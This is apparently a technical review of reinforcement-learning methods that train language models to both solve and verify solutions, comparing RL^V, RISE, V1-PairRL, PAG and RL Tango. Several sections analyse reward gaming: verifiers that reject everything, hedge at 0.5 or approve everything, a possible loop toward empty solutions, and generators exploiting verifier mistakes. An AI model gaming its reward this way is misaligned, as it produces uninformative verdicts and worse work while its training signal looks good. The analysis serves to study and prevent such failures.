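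MATH500 is a fairer test for the smallest model, because the model solved 54.6% of the problems. It judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly, so it can partly tell good solutions from bad ones. With four solutions per problem, weighting the votes by the model's verdicts also beat plain majority voting, by 1.9 percentage points for the largest model but only 0.2 for the middle one.

The gains in solving are small, 0.4 to 1.2 points, but RISE does not show the sharp trade-off that Sareen and colleagues found with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of verification prompts per step from 128 to up to 1,024, the verdicts kept improving, and solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again.

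### V1-PairRL: rewarding scores for pairs of solutions

In V1-PairRL, Singh and colleagues give the verifier two solutions at once. It writes an analysis and rates both from 1 to 10, and the method rescales the ratings to scores between 0 and 1. The objective has the same form as in RL^V,

J(θ) = J_Gen(θ) + λ · J_PairVerif(θ)

with λ = 1, but reinforcement learning now trains the verdicts too. If v is the score of a solution and y is its label, the verifier earns 1 − |v − y| for that solution, provided that v is within 0.2 of y. Otherwise it earns nothing. The reward for the verdict is the average over the two solutions.

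Suppose one solution is correct and the other is not:

| Score for the correct solution | Score for the incorrect solution | Reward without the 0.2 threshold | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 rank the solutions correctly, but with the threshold they receive no more reward than two scores of 0.5.

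Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems with tests. Standard reinforcement learning used all eight responses per problem for solutions, while V1-PairRL used four for solutions and four for verdicts. Each pair of solutions gets only one verdict, so the baseline for verdicts is the average reward across verification prompts rather than across several verdicts on the same pair.

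Singh and colleagues compared V1-PairRL with two other models. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. The other, V1-PointRL, had the same training setup as V1-PairRL but scored one solution at a time. The table gives V1-PairRL's lead in percentage points on three sets of programming-contest problems, as they presented it at a 2026 conference.

| Comparison | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
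|---|---|---|---|
| With standard RL, one solution per problem | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| With standard RL, both choosing among 16 solutions by pairwise tournament | +3.6 | +1.9 | +8.9 |
| With the pointwise twin, each choosing among 16 solutions in its own way | +6.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 |

V1-PairRL's lead over standard reinforcement learning is about the same with and without the tournament, so most of it seems to come from writing better solutions, even though V1-PairRL practised on half as many. There is less evidence that co-training made the model better at choosing among solutions. It may still have done so, since a lead on single solutions often shrinks once both models can choose among many, and this one stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues also trained the standard model for longer with fewer solutions per problem, which did not help.

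The comparison with the pointwise twin mixes the effect of training with the effect of the selection method. Even without this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 6.7 on CodeContests when it chose by tournament instead of by pointwise scores, so much of the lead in the last row could come from the tournament. Accuracy with one solution per problem is a cleaner test of the training. V1-PairRL also leads the twin on that measure, by about 6 points on CodeContests and by less on the other two sets.

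These numbers come from one small model and one kind of task. Singh and colleagues later extended the experiments to mathematics and to tasks without automatic checks. They report gains of 3.8 to 10 points over the two comparison models when choosing among several solutions.

### PAG: a verdict that decides whether to try again

In RL^V, RISE and V1-PairRL, the model's verdicts don't affect the solutions it writes in the same step. Jiang and colleagues put both roles into one episode. The model solves a problem, judges its solution, and writes a second one only if it judged the first one wrong. It gets a reward for each correct solution and each accurate verdict, both checked against an answer key. It also gets a bonus for correcting a mistake and a penalty for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one.

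This training raised the share of wrong solutions that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct recognised from 4.4% to 65.8%, and the share of correct solutions it recognised from 52.9% to 91.2%. On MATH500, 62.2% of its first attempts were right, compared with 61.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After it revised its answers, 65.2% were right.

A verdict can lead to a second attempt, and the reward for that attempt could also count towards the verdict. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by training the model on each turn's tokens using only that turn's reward. When they removed this restriction, the verifier ended up calling every solution wrong.

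To see why, suppose a solution has probability q of being correct and a second attempt would have the same probability, and ignore the bonus and the penalty. Approving the solution ends the episode and earns q on average. Rejecting it earns an average of 1 − q for the verdict and q for the second attempt, for a total of 1. Rejecting is therefore never worse, even when the model is nearly certain that the solution is correct. This experiment is the clearest evidence that only the verification reward should act on verdict tokens.

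### The "safe bet"

Singh and colleagues report two other ways in which training can fail. In one, which they call the safe bet, a verifier trained without the 0.2 threshold learns to give every solution a score of about 0.5, which is never very wrong but gives no information.

This explanation is incomplete, because hedging does not maximise the expected reward. Suppose the verifier believes that a solution is correct with probability q, and gives it the score v. Without the threshold, it earns v if the solution is correct and 1 − v if not. The expected reward is

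q·v + (1 − q)(1 − v) = (1 − q) + v(2q − 1)

This is a straight line in v. It slopes upwards if q is above one half, so the best score is 1, and downwards if q is below one half, so the best score is 0. A score of 0.5 always earns 0.5, which is the best available reward when q is one half and less than the best for every other q.

The threshold leaves the best score unchanged, but it makes hedging much more expensive. The table shows the expected reward for a verifier that is 60% sure that a solution is correct:

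| Score | Without the threshold | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without the threshold, raising the score from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the average reward by only 0.10, while the reward for a score of 1.0 varies between 0 and 1 between solutions. A verifier that is still weak will often be close to 50% sure, so training has to detect a very small gain in very noisy rewards. With the threshold, the same change in score gains 0.60. A more plausible explanation for why the threshold helps is therefore that the model had little incentive to stop hedging, even though hedging was never the best policy. The drawback is that raising the score from 0.5 to 0.7 now gains nothing, so the model has to produce some extreme scores by chance before it can learn from them.

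Neither version rewards calibrated scores, meaning scores that match the probability of being correct. A verifier that is 60% sure should give a score of 0.6, but a score of 1.0 earns more in both columns. A reward based on squared error, 1 − (v − y)², would fix this because its expected value is highest when v equals q. In the same example, a score of 0.6 would earn 0.76 on average and a score of 1.0 would earn 0.60. Under that reward, 0.5 would be the best score for a verifier that can't tell whether a solution is correct. The supervised loss in RL^V also favours calibrated probabilities.

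Calibration matters for V1-PairRL because the tournament treats a large gap between two ratings as a sign of confidence and gives that comparison more weight. Training pushes the ratings towards the extremes, which could make the gap less informative.

Singh and colleagues report this failure only briefly. They say that the pointwise twin needed the threshold for stable training, and that without it the model's ability to write solutions collapsed, but they don't show the training curves. It is also unclear why vague verdicts would cause this collapse. Perhaps a noisy verification reward disturbs the shared weights, but the paper doesn't test this.

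### The "empty solution loop"

The other failure is that the model drifts towards writing empty programs that are easy to reject. V1-PairRL's pairing rule is meant to prevent this by requiring at least one correct solution in each pair.

It is not obvious how the generator could gain from this, since the verification reward never acts on solution tokens. Write V(y) for the average reward that the model's verdicts earn on a solution y. (Using one solution instead of a pair keeps the formula short.) The expected verification reward on a problem x is the sum of π(y|x) · V(y) over all possible solutions. By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

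Σ π(y|x) · ∇V(y) + Σ V(y) · ∇π(y|x)

The left-hand sum improves the model's verdicts on the solutions it already writes. The right-hand sum would shift the model towards solutions that are easy to judge, such as empty programs, for which V(y) is close to 1. Following the whole gradient would therefore create the loop directly. But in the procedure that Singh and colleagues describe, the solutions are part of the verification prompt, so training follows only the left-hand sum. An empty program also earns a correctness reward of 0, which counts against it whenever another solution in its group is correct.

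Verification training can still change the solutions indirectly, through the shared weights, as Sareen and colleagues' experiment with λ shows, although nothing steers that change towards empty programs in particular. On hard problems, there may also be nothing to correct the change. If all four solutions fail, they all have an advantage of 0 and the correctness reward has no effect, but pairs of wrong solutions would still produce verification updates.

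A collapse could also start without the verifier. Singh and colleagues found that their model sometimes filled its programs with long comments until it ran out of space, earned no reward, and training collapsed. They fixed this by changing the prompt for writing solutions. If a run drifted into worthless solutions for a reason like this, it would produce more and more pairs that are easy to reject. Its verification reward would rise as its solutions got worse, which from the outside would look the same as the loop.

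The paper does not settle which of these happened. It says the generator "may" collapse, and includes no run that differs only in the pairing rule. Singh and colleagues call both fixes necessary in their conference slides, but the result they cite there concerns only the threshold. The empty solution loop is therefore best treated as a plausible risk that still needs to be tested.

The pairing rule makes sense because training on two wrong solutions does little to help a verifier pick the better one. But it also means the verifier isn't trained on problems that the generator never solves, so its scores may not reliably show whether any of the solutions is good enough to use.

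### When most solutions are wrong, or most are right

A verifier can also earn reward just by learning which label is more common. If 80% of the solutions are wrong, a model that always answers "No" is right 80% of the time without reading them. Researchers call this uneven split of labels class imbalance.

This tendency can be hard to correct with reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers "No" 98% of the time, and training samples eight verdicts on a correct solution. The chance that all eight are "No" is 85% (0.98 to the eighth power). All eight then earn the same reward, so with GRPO the model learns nothing from the group.

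In co-training, the balance of correct and wrong solutions shifts as the generator improves. The largest model in RISE solved 17.5% of benchmark problems before training and 42.9% afterwards. On easier problems, a similar gain could make most solutions correct where most had been wrong, and a verifier that had learned to reject by default would then have to learn to accept by default.

Sareen and colleagues balance the classes by oversampling, or repeating examples of the rarer label. In a batch with 8 correct and 32 incorrect solutions, each correct one would count four times. This uses all the data but works badly when a batch has only one or two correct solutions, so they make sure the batches are large enough.

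Filtering is another option, and it would take little extra computation in RISE. Each step produces 8,192 solutions and needs only 128 for verification, so picking 64 correct and 64 incorrect ones would usually be easy. Liu and colleagues don't describe such a rule, which may partly explain why their smallest model did no better at verification than if it had rejected every solution.

V1-PairRL's pairing rule only partly balances the correct and incorrect labels. A pair with one correct and one incorrect solution is balanced, but the rule also allows pairs in which both are correct. The table counts the possible pairs among four solutions. The last column gives the average reward for rating every solution 10 out of 10 if training used all allowed pairs equally.

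| Correct solutions out of four | Pairs with one correct | Pairs with two correct | Pairs with none, which the rule excludes | Reward for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | no training |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |

A verifier that approves every solution therefore gets a higher reward as the generator improves, and the 0.2 threshold does not prevent this. Using only pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution would hold the reward for approving everything at 0.5, but the verifier would then never learn that two solutions can both be right.

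RL^V's verifier trains on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so its scores are calibrated for that mixture. Suppose it gives a solution a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, on a set of problems where only 20% of solutions are correct. The prior odds there are 1 to 4 instead of even, so the solution's real chance of being correct is about 50%. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because the order of the scores stays the same, but it matters when a score has to pass a fixed threshold. Sareen and colleagues use a threshold to decide whether the model should try again with longer solutions, and on hard problems an overconfident score would make it stop too early.

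## Does the verifier need the current generator's solutions?

The case for online data rests on the claim that a verifier does worse when the solutions change. Solutions clearly do change during training. Singh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models reason longer, so many responses hit the length limit. They also used no penalty to keep the model near its starting point. It is less obvious whether such changes hurt a verifier.

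### How much a shift can hurt

Suppose a verifier stays fixed while the generator's solutions go from an old distribution P to a new distribution Q, both over pairs of a problem and a solution. Let M be the set of pairs that the verifier misjudges. A solution is correct or incorrect regardless of which generator wrote it, so M stays the same. The verifier's error rate is the probability that a pair falls in M, and it obeys

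|Q(M) − P(M)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of pairs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no solutions in common.

This inequality allows for harm but doesn't show that any occurs. A verifier would get worse by the full amount the inequality allows if it misjudged exactly the solutions that have become more common, and would improve by the same amount if it misjudged exactly those that have become rarer.

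For text, the limit is also very loose. Suppose the old generator always started its last line with "So" and the new one always starts it with "Therefore". The two never write the same solution, so the distance is 1 and the inequality allows any error rate, but a reasonable verifier would hardly be affected. The effect on the error rate depends on whether the solutions have changed in a way that this particular verifier gets wrong.

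Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, and the generator is right 20% of the time. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 incorrect ones, so 18 of the 42 accepted solutions (43%) are correct. The generator then improves until it is right 60% of the time. If the verifier still accepts 30% of incorrect solutions, it accepts 54 correct and 12 incorrect ones, so 82% of the accepted solutions are correct. But the remaining mistakes might be subtler. If the verifier accepts 70% of them, it accepts 28 incorrect solutions, and the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls to 66%.

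| Generator | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions accepted | Verifier's error rate | Accepted solutions that are correct | Gain over picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 30% | 26% | 43% | 23 points |
| After, same kinds of mistakes | 60% | 30% | 18% | 82% | 22 points |
| After, subtler mistakes | 60% | 70% | 34% | 66% | 6 points |

The higher pass rate did no harm here. In the second row, the total variation distance is at least 0.4, because the share of correct solutions rose by 40 points, yet the error rate fell. As long as the two acceptance rates stay fixed, a better generator always makes accepted solutions more trustworthy. (Rejections become less trustworthy: the share of rejected solutions that are really wrong falls from 97% to 82%. That matters if a rejection triggers another attempt.)

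The new kind of mistake causes the damage in the third row. The last column shows this best because, although 66% is still higher than the original 43%, the verifier now adds very little to what the generator achieves alone.

A generator's mistakes may become subtler as it improves. It tends to master easier problems first, so its remaining mistakes are on harder problems, which a verifier may also struggle with. But a better generator might write more clearly, which would make its mistakes easier to spot. We can only learn which effect is larger from experiments.

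### Two direct tests

Singh et al. and Liu et al. each trained one model to solve and verify, and compared online with offline solutions. In both experiments, the model still wrote its own verdicts during training, so "offline" refers only to the solutions it judged.

Before training, Singh and colleagues had the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write eight solutions to each programming problem. They used these offline solutions in the verification prompts throughout the run. The comparison model, V1-PairRL, trained on online data by judging pairs of its current solutions. Both models then chose among their own solutions by tournament, with two comparisons per solution. V1-PairRL did better on all three sets of contest problems, reaching 53.9% on LiveCodeBench v5.

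Liu and colleagues instead used offline data from the end of training. They trained a model only to solve problems, then added solutions from its last checkpoint, at step 96, to the training set of a new run. The new run used the same batch size and share of verification data as RISE. The resulting models solved problems about as well as the online ones, but their verification accuracy was much lower than the online models' 69% to 75%.

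| | Singh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | one, with 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion |
| Task | programming | mathematics |
| Source of offline solutions | the model before training | the end of a separate, solving-only run |
| What they measured | accuracy after choosing a solution | solving and verifying, separately |
| Result with offline solutions | lower on all three benchmarks | solving about level, verifying clearly worse |

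The two results agree even though the offline data were very different, which makes them somewhat more convincing. However, neither paper describes repeating the runs with other random seeds. A score of 53.9% on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5 has a standard error of about 3 points. Winning on three benchmarks is more convincing than winning on one, but all three benchmarks compared the same two trained models, so one lucky training run could account for all three wins.

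Singh and colleagues' measure also combines the ability to produce solutions with the ability to choose among them, so a model can score lower after a tournament because it had worse solutions or because it chose badly. Liu and colleagues measure the two abilities separately, but their result has other possible explanations.

The balance of labels may explain some of the drop. The solving-only models got between 55% and 75% of MATH500 right and had been through their training problems 12 times, so the stored solutions to those problems were probably mostly correct. The online runs began with untrained models that solved between 1% and 18% of the benchmark problems, which gave their verifiers many more wrong solutions to train on. Verifiers that lean towards rejecting score better on these benchmarks, so some of the drop could come from a different default answer. Testing both verifiers on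 equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions would show whether it does. Singh and colleagues' test is less affected, because a tendency to rate everything high or low doesn't change which solution wins a comparison.

Repetition could also matter. With 128 verification prompts per step, an online run uses about 12,300 different solutions in 96 steps. The offline run made 12 passes through a training set that included the offline solutions, so the model probably saw the same ones repeatedly and could have memorised their labels. In that case, the online models benefited partly from variety, which a larger stored collection could also provide.

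I still think the two experiments are moderate evidence that small models become better verifiers when trained on fresh solutions. They don't show how fresh the solutions have to be, because both compare the current generator only with a distant one. *Soft-SVeRL* also reports a gain from on-policy replay, which I discuss in "When the model's own verdicts become its reward".

### General reward models on a specialised generator

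The mismatch should be even larger for a verifier that has never seen any version of the generator. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who wrote *Generative Verifiers*.) They used GRPO to train two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, to solve mathematics problems and verify their own solutions. They compared ways of choosing among 16 solutions per problem, including an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters that scores every step. The table gives average accuracy in percent over their five benchmarks.

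| Method | 7-billion model | 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.8 | 56.6 |
| Best of 16 by the external reward model | 45.4 | 58.6 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| Vote of 16 weighted by the model's own verdicts | 49.2 | 66.4 |

The external reward model improved accuracy by only about 2 points. Plain majority voting beat it on every benchmark for both models, and also beat two methods that used the reward model to guide solutions step by step. Zhang, Xu and colleagues call the gains from external reward models marginal and attribute their small size to distribution shift. In their view, reinforcement learning leaves the generator with a narrow range of solutions that differ from the ordinary data used to train the reward model.

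That explanation is plausible, but the methods in the table differ in more than the source of their training data. The external reward model's scores were used for best-of-N selection, which one large scoring mistake can ruin, while the model's own verdicts were used in a weighted vote. Using the external scores as vote weights would have made the comparison fairer. Retraining the same reward model on the new generator's solutions and checking whether the gains grew would test the explanation more directly.

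The weighted vote is also weaker evidence about the model's own verdicts than it seems. Each solution counts for 1 + α·s votes, where s is the probability of "Yes" and α sets how much the verdict matters. For the smaller model on MATH500, the best α was 0.1, so a fully approved solution counts for 1.1 votes and a fully rejected one for 1. With 16 solutions, this formula lets the verdicts break ties but never overturn a lead. If one answer has eight votes and another has seven, the seven count for at most 7.7 and the eight for at least 8.

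An α of 0.03 would break every tie the same way as 0.1, yet Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 92.6% for 0.03 and 93.6% for 0.1. If they applied the formula as written, the difference must come from chance variation between sets of samples. Majority voting scored 91.0%, so much of the smaller model's gain on this benchmark could also be noise. The larger model used an α of 1, which lets the verdicts overturn a lead of nearly two to one, and its average gain over majority voting was under 1 point.

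Zhang, Xu and colleagues also measured how often the verdicts were correct. The larger model judged 87.2% of its own MATH500 solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% before training. GPT-4o scored 85.2%, DeepSeek-V3 89.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 90.2%. Approving every solution would have been right about 84% of the time, so all these margins are small. On AIME 2024, the smaller model judged 56.7% of its solutions correctly, about what it would have scored by rejecting all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.3%.

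Two of the three larger models judged the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions better than it did, although none of the three had trained as verifiers on those solutions. A strong verifier can apparently make up for not having trained on the generator's solutions. Fresh solutions are therefore likely to matter most when the verifier is no more capable than the generator, which is always true when they are the same network.

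For their own training data, Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose a compromise between fully online and offline. They kept solutions from recent training steps in a buffer and dropped older ones, so that the verifier wouldn't learn from the crude solutions of early training. Correct solutions soon dominated the buffer, so they changed the verification reward. If 12 of 16 solutions to a problem are correct, the verifier earns 0.5 for recognising a correct one and 1.5 for recognising an incorrect one.

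This reweighting should have almost no effect under the standard GRPO formula. All the verdicts in a group concern the same solution, so every right verdict gets the same reward and every wrong one gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the size of that reward, whether it is 0.5 or 1.5. The only exception is when a problem's solutions are all correct or all incorrect, because every verdict then gets 0 and training skips the group. If the new reward helped, it probably did so by filtering out such problems.

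### When stored correct solutions are enough

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question with learning theory. Its verifier reads a solution step by step and decides whether each step is valid, given that the earlier ones are. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts an invalid step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a valid one. In the example above, subtler errors in the solutions led the verifier to make more soundness mistakes at the level of whole solutions, accepting 70% of incorrect solutions instead of 30%.

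Never making one kind of mistake can require a learner to make many more of the other kind. Suppose the right verifier is one of 1,024 candidates, and the learner finds out after each verdict whether it was right. If the learner is allowed to make both kinds of mistake, it can give the verdict that most of the remaining candidates would give. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those candidates, so the learner makes at most 10 mistakes.

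A learner that must never accept an invalid solution may make 1,023 mistakes. This can happen when each candidate verifier rejects exactly one solution and no two reject the same one. The learner then has to reject every solution that any remaining candidate rejects, and each mistake rules out only one candidate. If the learner is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every solution until it accepts the invalid one, which identifies the right verifier after a single mistake.

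Balcan and colleagues use such verifiers to improve a weak generator. Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of writing a valid next step whenever the steps so far are valid. It would complete a valid ten-step solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for learned verifiers. In their system, soundness mistakes determine how often the final solution is wrong, while completeness mistakes mostly make the system answer "I don't know". The generator's weights never change, but the distribution of solutions the verifier receives still does, because each verdict affects which step comes next. Using a verifier can therefore cause distribution shift, as can training a generator.

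The result on offline data applies when every problem has a small set of correct solutions and the training data contain all of them. A step then counts as valid exactly when the solution up to and including that step matches the beginning of one in the set, so no expert has to label steps during training.

The stored solutions only provide the labels, much as an answer key does in RISE. The verifier still trains on steps that the generator writes in response to the verifier's current verdicts. But the list of stored solutions must include every correct route, or the verifier would learn to reject valid steps. This condition is hard to meet. Someone could solve Tim's cable problem by taking 20% off the bundle or off each service separately, and could word either solution in countless ways.

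Balcan and colleagues also prove that fully offline training, where the verifier learns only from records of the generator working with a perfect verifier, can be worse. They construct a generator that often proposes one particular invalid step, but only after the verifier has rejected a valid one. A perfect verifier never rejects a valid step, so the records never show this behaviour. A learned verifier will sometimes reject a valid step, and it then faces an invalid step that it has never seen.

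A learner that trains on m records to choose from a set of verifiers of complexity d (its VC dimension) must either reject valid steps at a rate that doesn't shrink with more data or have a soundness error of order d/m. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m. If d is 100 and m is 10,000, these soundness errors are roughly 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The completeness error under interactive training can still be around 1%, so the advantage is in soundness. Balcan and colleagues note that earlier theory, which counted all errors together, had found that offline training could do just as well.

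The theorem shows that a bad case exists, but real language models may not behave like the constructed generator. A model that revises its work after criticism does, however, react to the verifier in a similar way. Earlier work by Balcan and colleagues shows that when solutions come from one fixed distribution, unaffected by the verifier, a number of stored examples proportional to d is enough to learn a good, though not perfectly sound, verifier. Cobbe and colleagues' setup is close to this case because the generator is already trained and the verifier only chooses among its solutions.

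### Does online training make a verifier narrow?

A verifier that trains only on one generator's current solutions might judge other models' solutions poorly. It might also lose the ability to recognize mistakes that its generator no longer makes. These weaknesses do no harm while the verifier judges only that generator's solutions, but they would matter to a developer who wanted to use it with other models.

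There is little evidence on this so far. In slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues report that RISE models beat off-the-shelf verifiers on other models' solutions as well as on their own. The paper's test on the models' own solutions compared them with GPT-4o and Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter verifier from 2023. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also tests transfer to another model's solutions. The section "Do solving and verifying improve together?" discusses that test.

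The RISE result is evidence against extreme narrowness, since a verifier that had learned only the quirks of its own solutions should have done worse than a general one. But it doesn't rule out milder narrowness. A verifier can beat GPT-4o on other models' solutions and still do much better on its own solutions, or do worse than it would have with more varied training data.

A better test would train two verifiers in the same way, each on a different generator's solutions, and then have each verifier judge both sets. If each did clearly better on its own generator's solutions, that would show that the verifiers are narrow and support the claim that they need in-distribution data. If they did equally well on both sets, online data would matter less than its supporters think. Developers who want a more general verifier could mix older solutions, or solutions from other models, into the online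 data. It would be useful to measure how much of the benefit of fresh solutions remains after mixing.

### Online data with a separate verifier

The inequality holds no matter which network produces the verdicts, so a separate verifier that trains online, like the one in *RL Tango*, is protected against stale data in the same way.

In the conference slides for *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang notes that external verifiers haven't seen the trained model's solutions, and proposes using a single model for both roles. Training an external verifier on those solutions would also remove the mismatch, so the mismatch is a reason to use online data but not necessarily to share weights. The experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't show which remedy is better, because the solver and verifier shared weights in every model they compared.

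If developers need the verifier only after training, separate weights have a small advantage. Developers can train a separate verifier on the finished generator's solutions without changing the generator. In a shared network, that last round of verification training would also change the generator, so its new solutions would differ slightly from the ones the verifier was trained on.

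## One shared model or a separate verifier

Shared-weight and separate verifiers can both train on the generator's current solutions, so the benefit of fresh data isn't a reason to prefer either design. A separate verifier needs more memory, but it might be more accurate or make different mistakes from the generator.

### Memory and computation

A generator with 8 billion parameters normally needs 16 GB of memory to hold its weights when in use, at 2 bytes per weight. Training it with Adam, the most common optimiser, takes about 128 GB, because each weight then needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages.

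| Setup | In use | In training |
|---|---|---|
| One network for both roles | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Generator plus a frozen verifier of the same size | 32 GB | 144 GB |
| Generator plus a verifier that also trains | 32 GB | 256 GB |

The table leaves out the memory for the text and for the reference copies that many runs keep, which take 16 GB for each network in training. On 80 GB GPUs, the weights and optimiser data need at least two GPUs for one network in training and at least four for two networks.

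Developers can avoid some of this memory use. If the two networks train in turns, developers can keep the idle one's gradients and averages in ordinary computer memory, which reduces the GPU total to about 144 GB. After training, they can generate all the solutions first and then load the verifier. But Sareen and colleagues point out that if both models have to be ready at once, the verifier takes up space that a larger generator could use. The same 32 GB could hold one model with 16 billion parameters that does both jobs.

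The amount of computation depends much more on the length of the verdicts than on whether the generator and verifier share weights. Suppose the generator writes 16 solutions of 1,000 tokens each. One-word verdicts add about 16 tokens to those 16,000. A written check of 1,000 tokens per solution doubles the total, and averaging 32 such checks per solution, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Generative Verifiers*, multiplies it by 33. A separate verifier of the same size would need just as many tokens. Since one written check per solution takes as much computation as generating 16 more solutions, it is only worthwhile if it beats a majority vote over 32 solutions.

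If the Yes-or-No question comes right after the solution, a shared model can reuse its processing of everything before the question, while a separate verifier has to read the whole solution. This saves some time, but reading a solution takes much less time than writing it. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, measured 0.93 seconds for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score a solution of 12,000 tokens. A generator that writes 50 tokens per second would take four minutes to produce a solution of that length.

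Sareen and colleagues describe RL^V's verifier as essentially free because sharing the network saves memory and the one-word verdict saves computation. A separate verifier with one-word verdicts would keep most of the saving in computation.

### Accuracy when both verifiers learn from the same run

Sareen and colleagues compared accuracy most directly. Besides RL^V, they trained a separate verifier on the solutions logged during the same run. On a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the two verifiers were about equally accurate. Sharing a model therefore did little harm to the verifier's accuracy, at least in a small model. It also did not clearly improve that accuracy, which counts against the claim that learning to solve problems makes a model better at judging solutions.

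Sharing a model with the verifier can improve or worsen the generator, as RL^V's results with leave-one-out PPO and GRPO show. Training a separate verifier does neither, because it doesn't change the generator. A separate verifier can also be larger than the generator, but the comparison doesn't show how much a larger verifier would have helped.

The form of the verdict mattered more than whether the solver and verifier shared a network. Adding a scoring head to the shared network worked less well than asking it the Yes-or-No question, whether the head classified solutions or predicted a numerical score. Sareen and colleagues also tested the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected rewards. They averaged its estimates over all the tokens of a solution. This worked as a verifier on MATH500, but less well than RL^V's verdicts.

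Another experiment used a trained RL^V model as a separate verifier for the model it had started from. The starting model solved 34.1% of problems with one sample, compared with 58.6% for the trained model. Weighting the starting model's votes by the trained model's verdicts beat plain majority voting by 5%, and with many samples it brought the starting model close to the trained model's accuracy. So the verifier could judge solutions from a much weaker generator, although it had seen similar solutions early in its own training.

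### Two networks trained in turns

*RL Tango* gets in-distribution data without sharing weights, because its verifier always judges solutions from the current generator. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and first learns from worked solutions to divide its reasoning into marked steps. The verifier starts from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics but can read longer texts. The verifier trains alone for 40 updates, and then the two take turns, with three generator updates for each verifier update.

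For a solution with K steps, the verifier writes a judgment of each step and then a final verdict. A step that it calls correct earns the generator 1/K, and a step that it calls incorrect earns −1/K. The method puts these rewards on a common scale across all the steps in the group, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's step advantage is the sum of the scaled rewards for its own step and all later ones. The total advantage is

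A = (1 − α) · A_outcome + α · A_step

where A_outcome is the usual advantage from the answer key. With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, so that the generator has less opportunity to exploit the verifier's mistakes late in training.

Suppose a group contains only solutions B and D to Tim's cable problem, each with three steps. B wrongly prices the bundle at 8 dollars, then correctly adds Netflix to get 18 and subtracts from 60 to get 42. D makes no mistakes. If the verifier judges every step correctly, the advantages at α = 0.1 are:

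| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution D, step advantage | +1.34 | +0.89 | +0.45 |
| Solution D, total | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.94 |
| Solution B, step advantage | −1.34 | +0.89 | +0.45 |
| Solution B, total | −1.03 | −0.81 | −0.86 |

The answer key alone would penalise all of B equally. The step judgments shift some of the penalty onto the 8-dollar mistake, but the answer key still has the larger effect. The step judgments matter more when every solution in the group is wrong, because the outcome advantage is then 0 and the generator can learn only from them.

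Training rewards the verifier mainly for a final verdict that matches the answer key, and less for following the required format. No one labels the steps, but the verifier's step judgments can still improve because they come before the verdict, and checking steps carefully makes a correct verdict more likely. The reward doesn't guarantee better step judgments, since a verifier can reach the right verdict after misidentifying which step is wrong.

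On ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the trained verifier scored 43.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same family and size, scored 32.6, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5. So training on final verdicts alone seems to produce useful step judgments.

Early in training, the verifier collapsed into calling every solution incorrect, because most of them were. *RL Tango* fixes this by multiplying the verifier's advantages by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of each label's count, which gives the rarer label more weight. With 20 correct and 80 incorrect solutions, each correct one counts twice as much as each incorrect one. The factor is applied after dividing by the standard deviation, so that division can't cancel it.

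After 200 generator updates, the average over five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. The rise on MATH500 from 74.6% to 81.4% is stronger evidence than the rise on AIME 2025 from three solved problems to six, because MATH500 has 500 problems.

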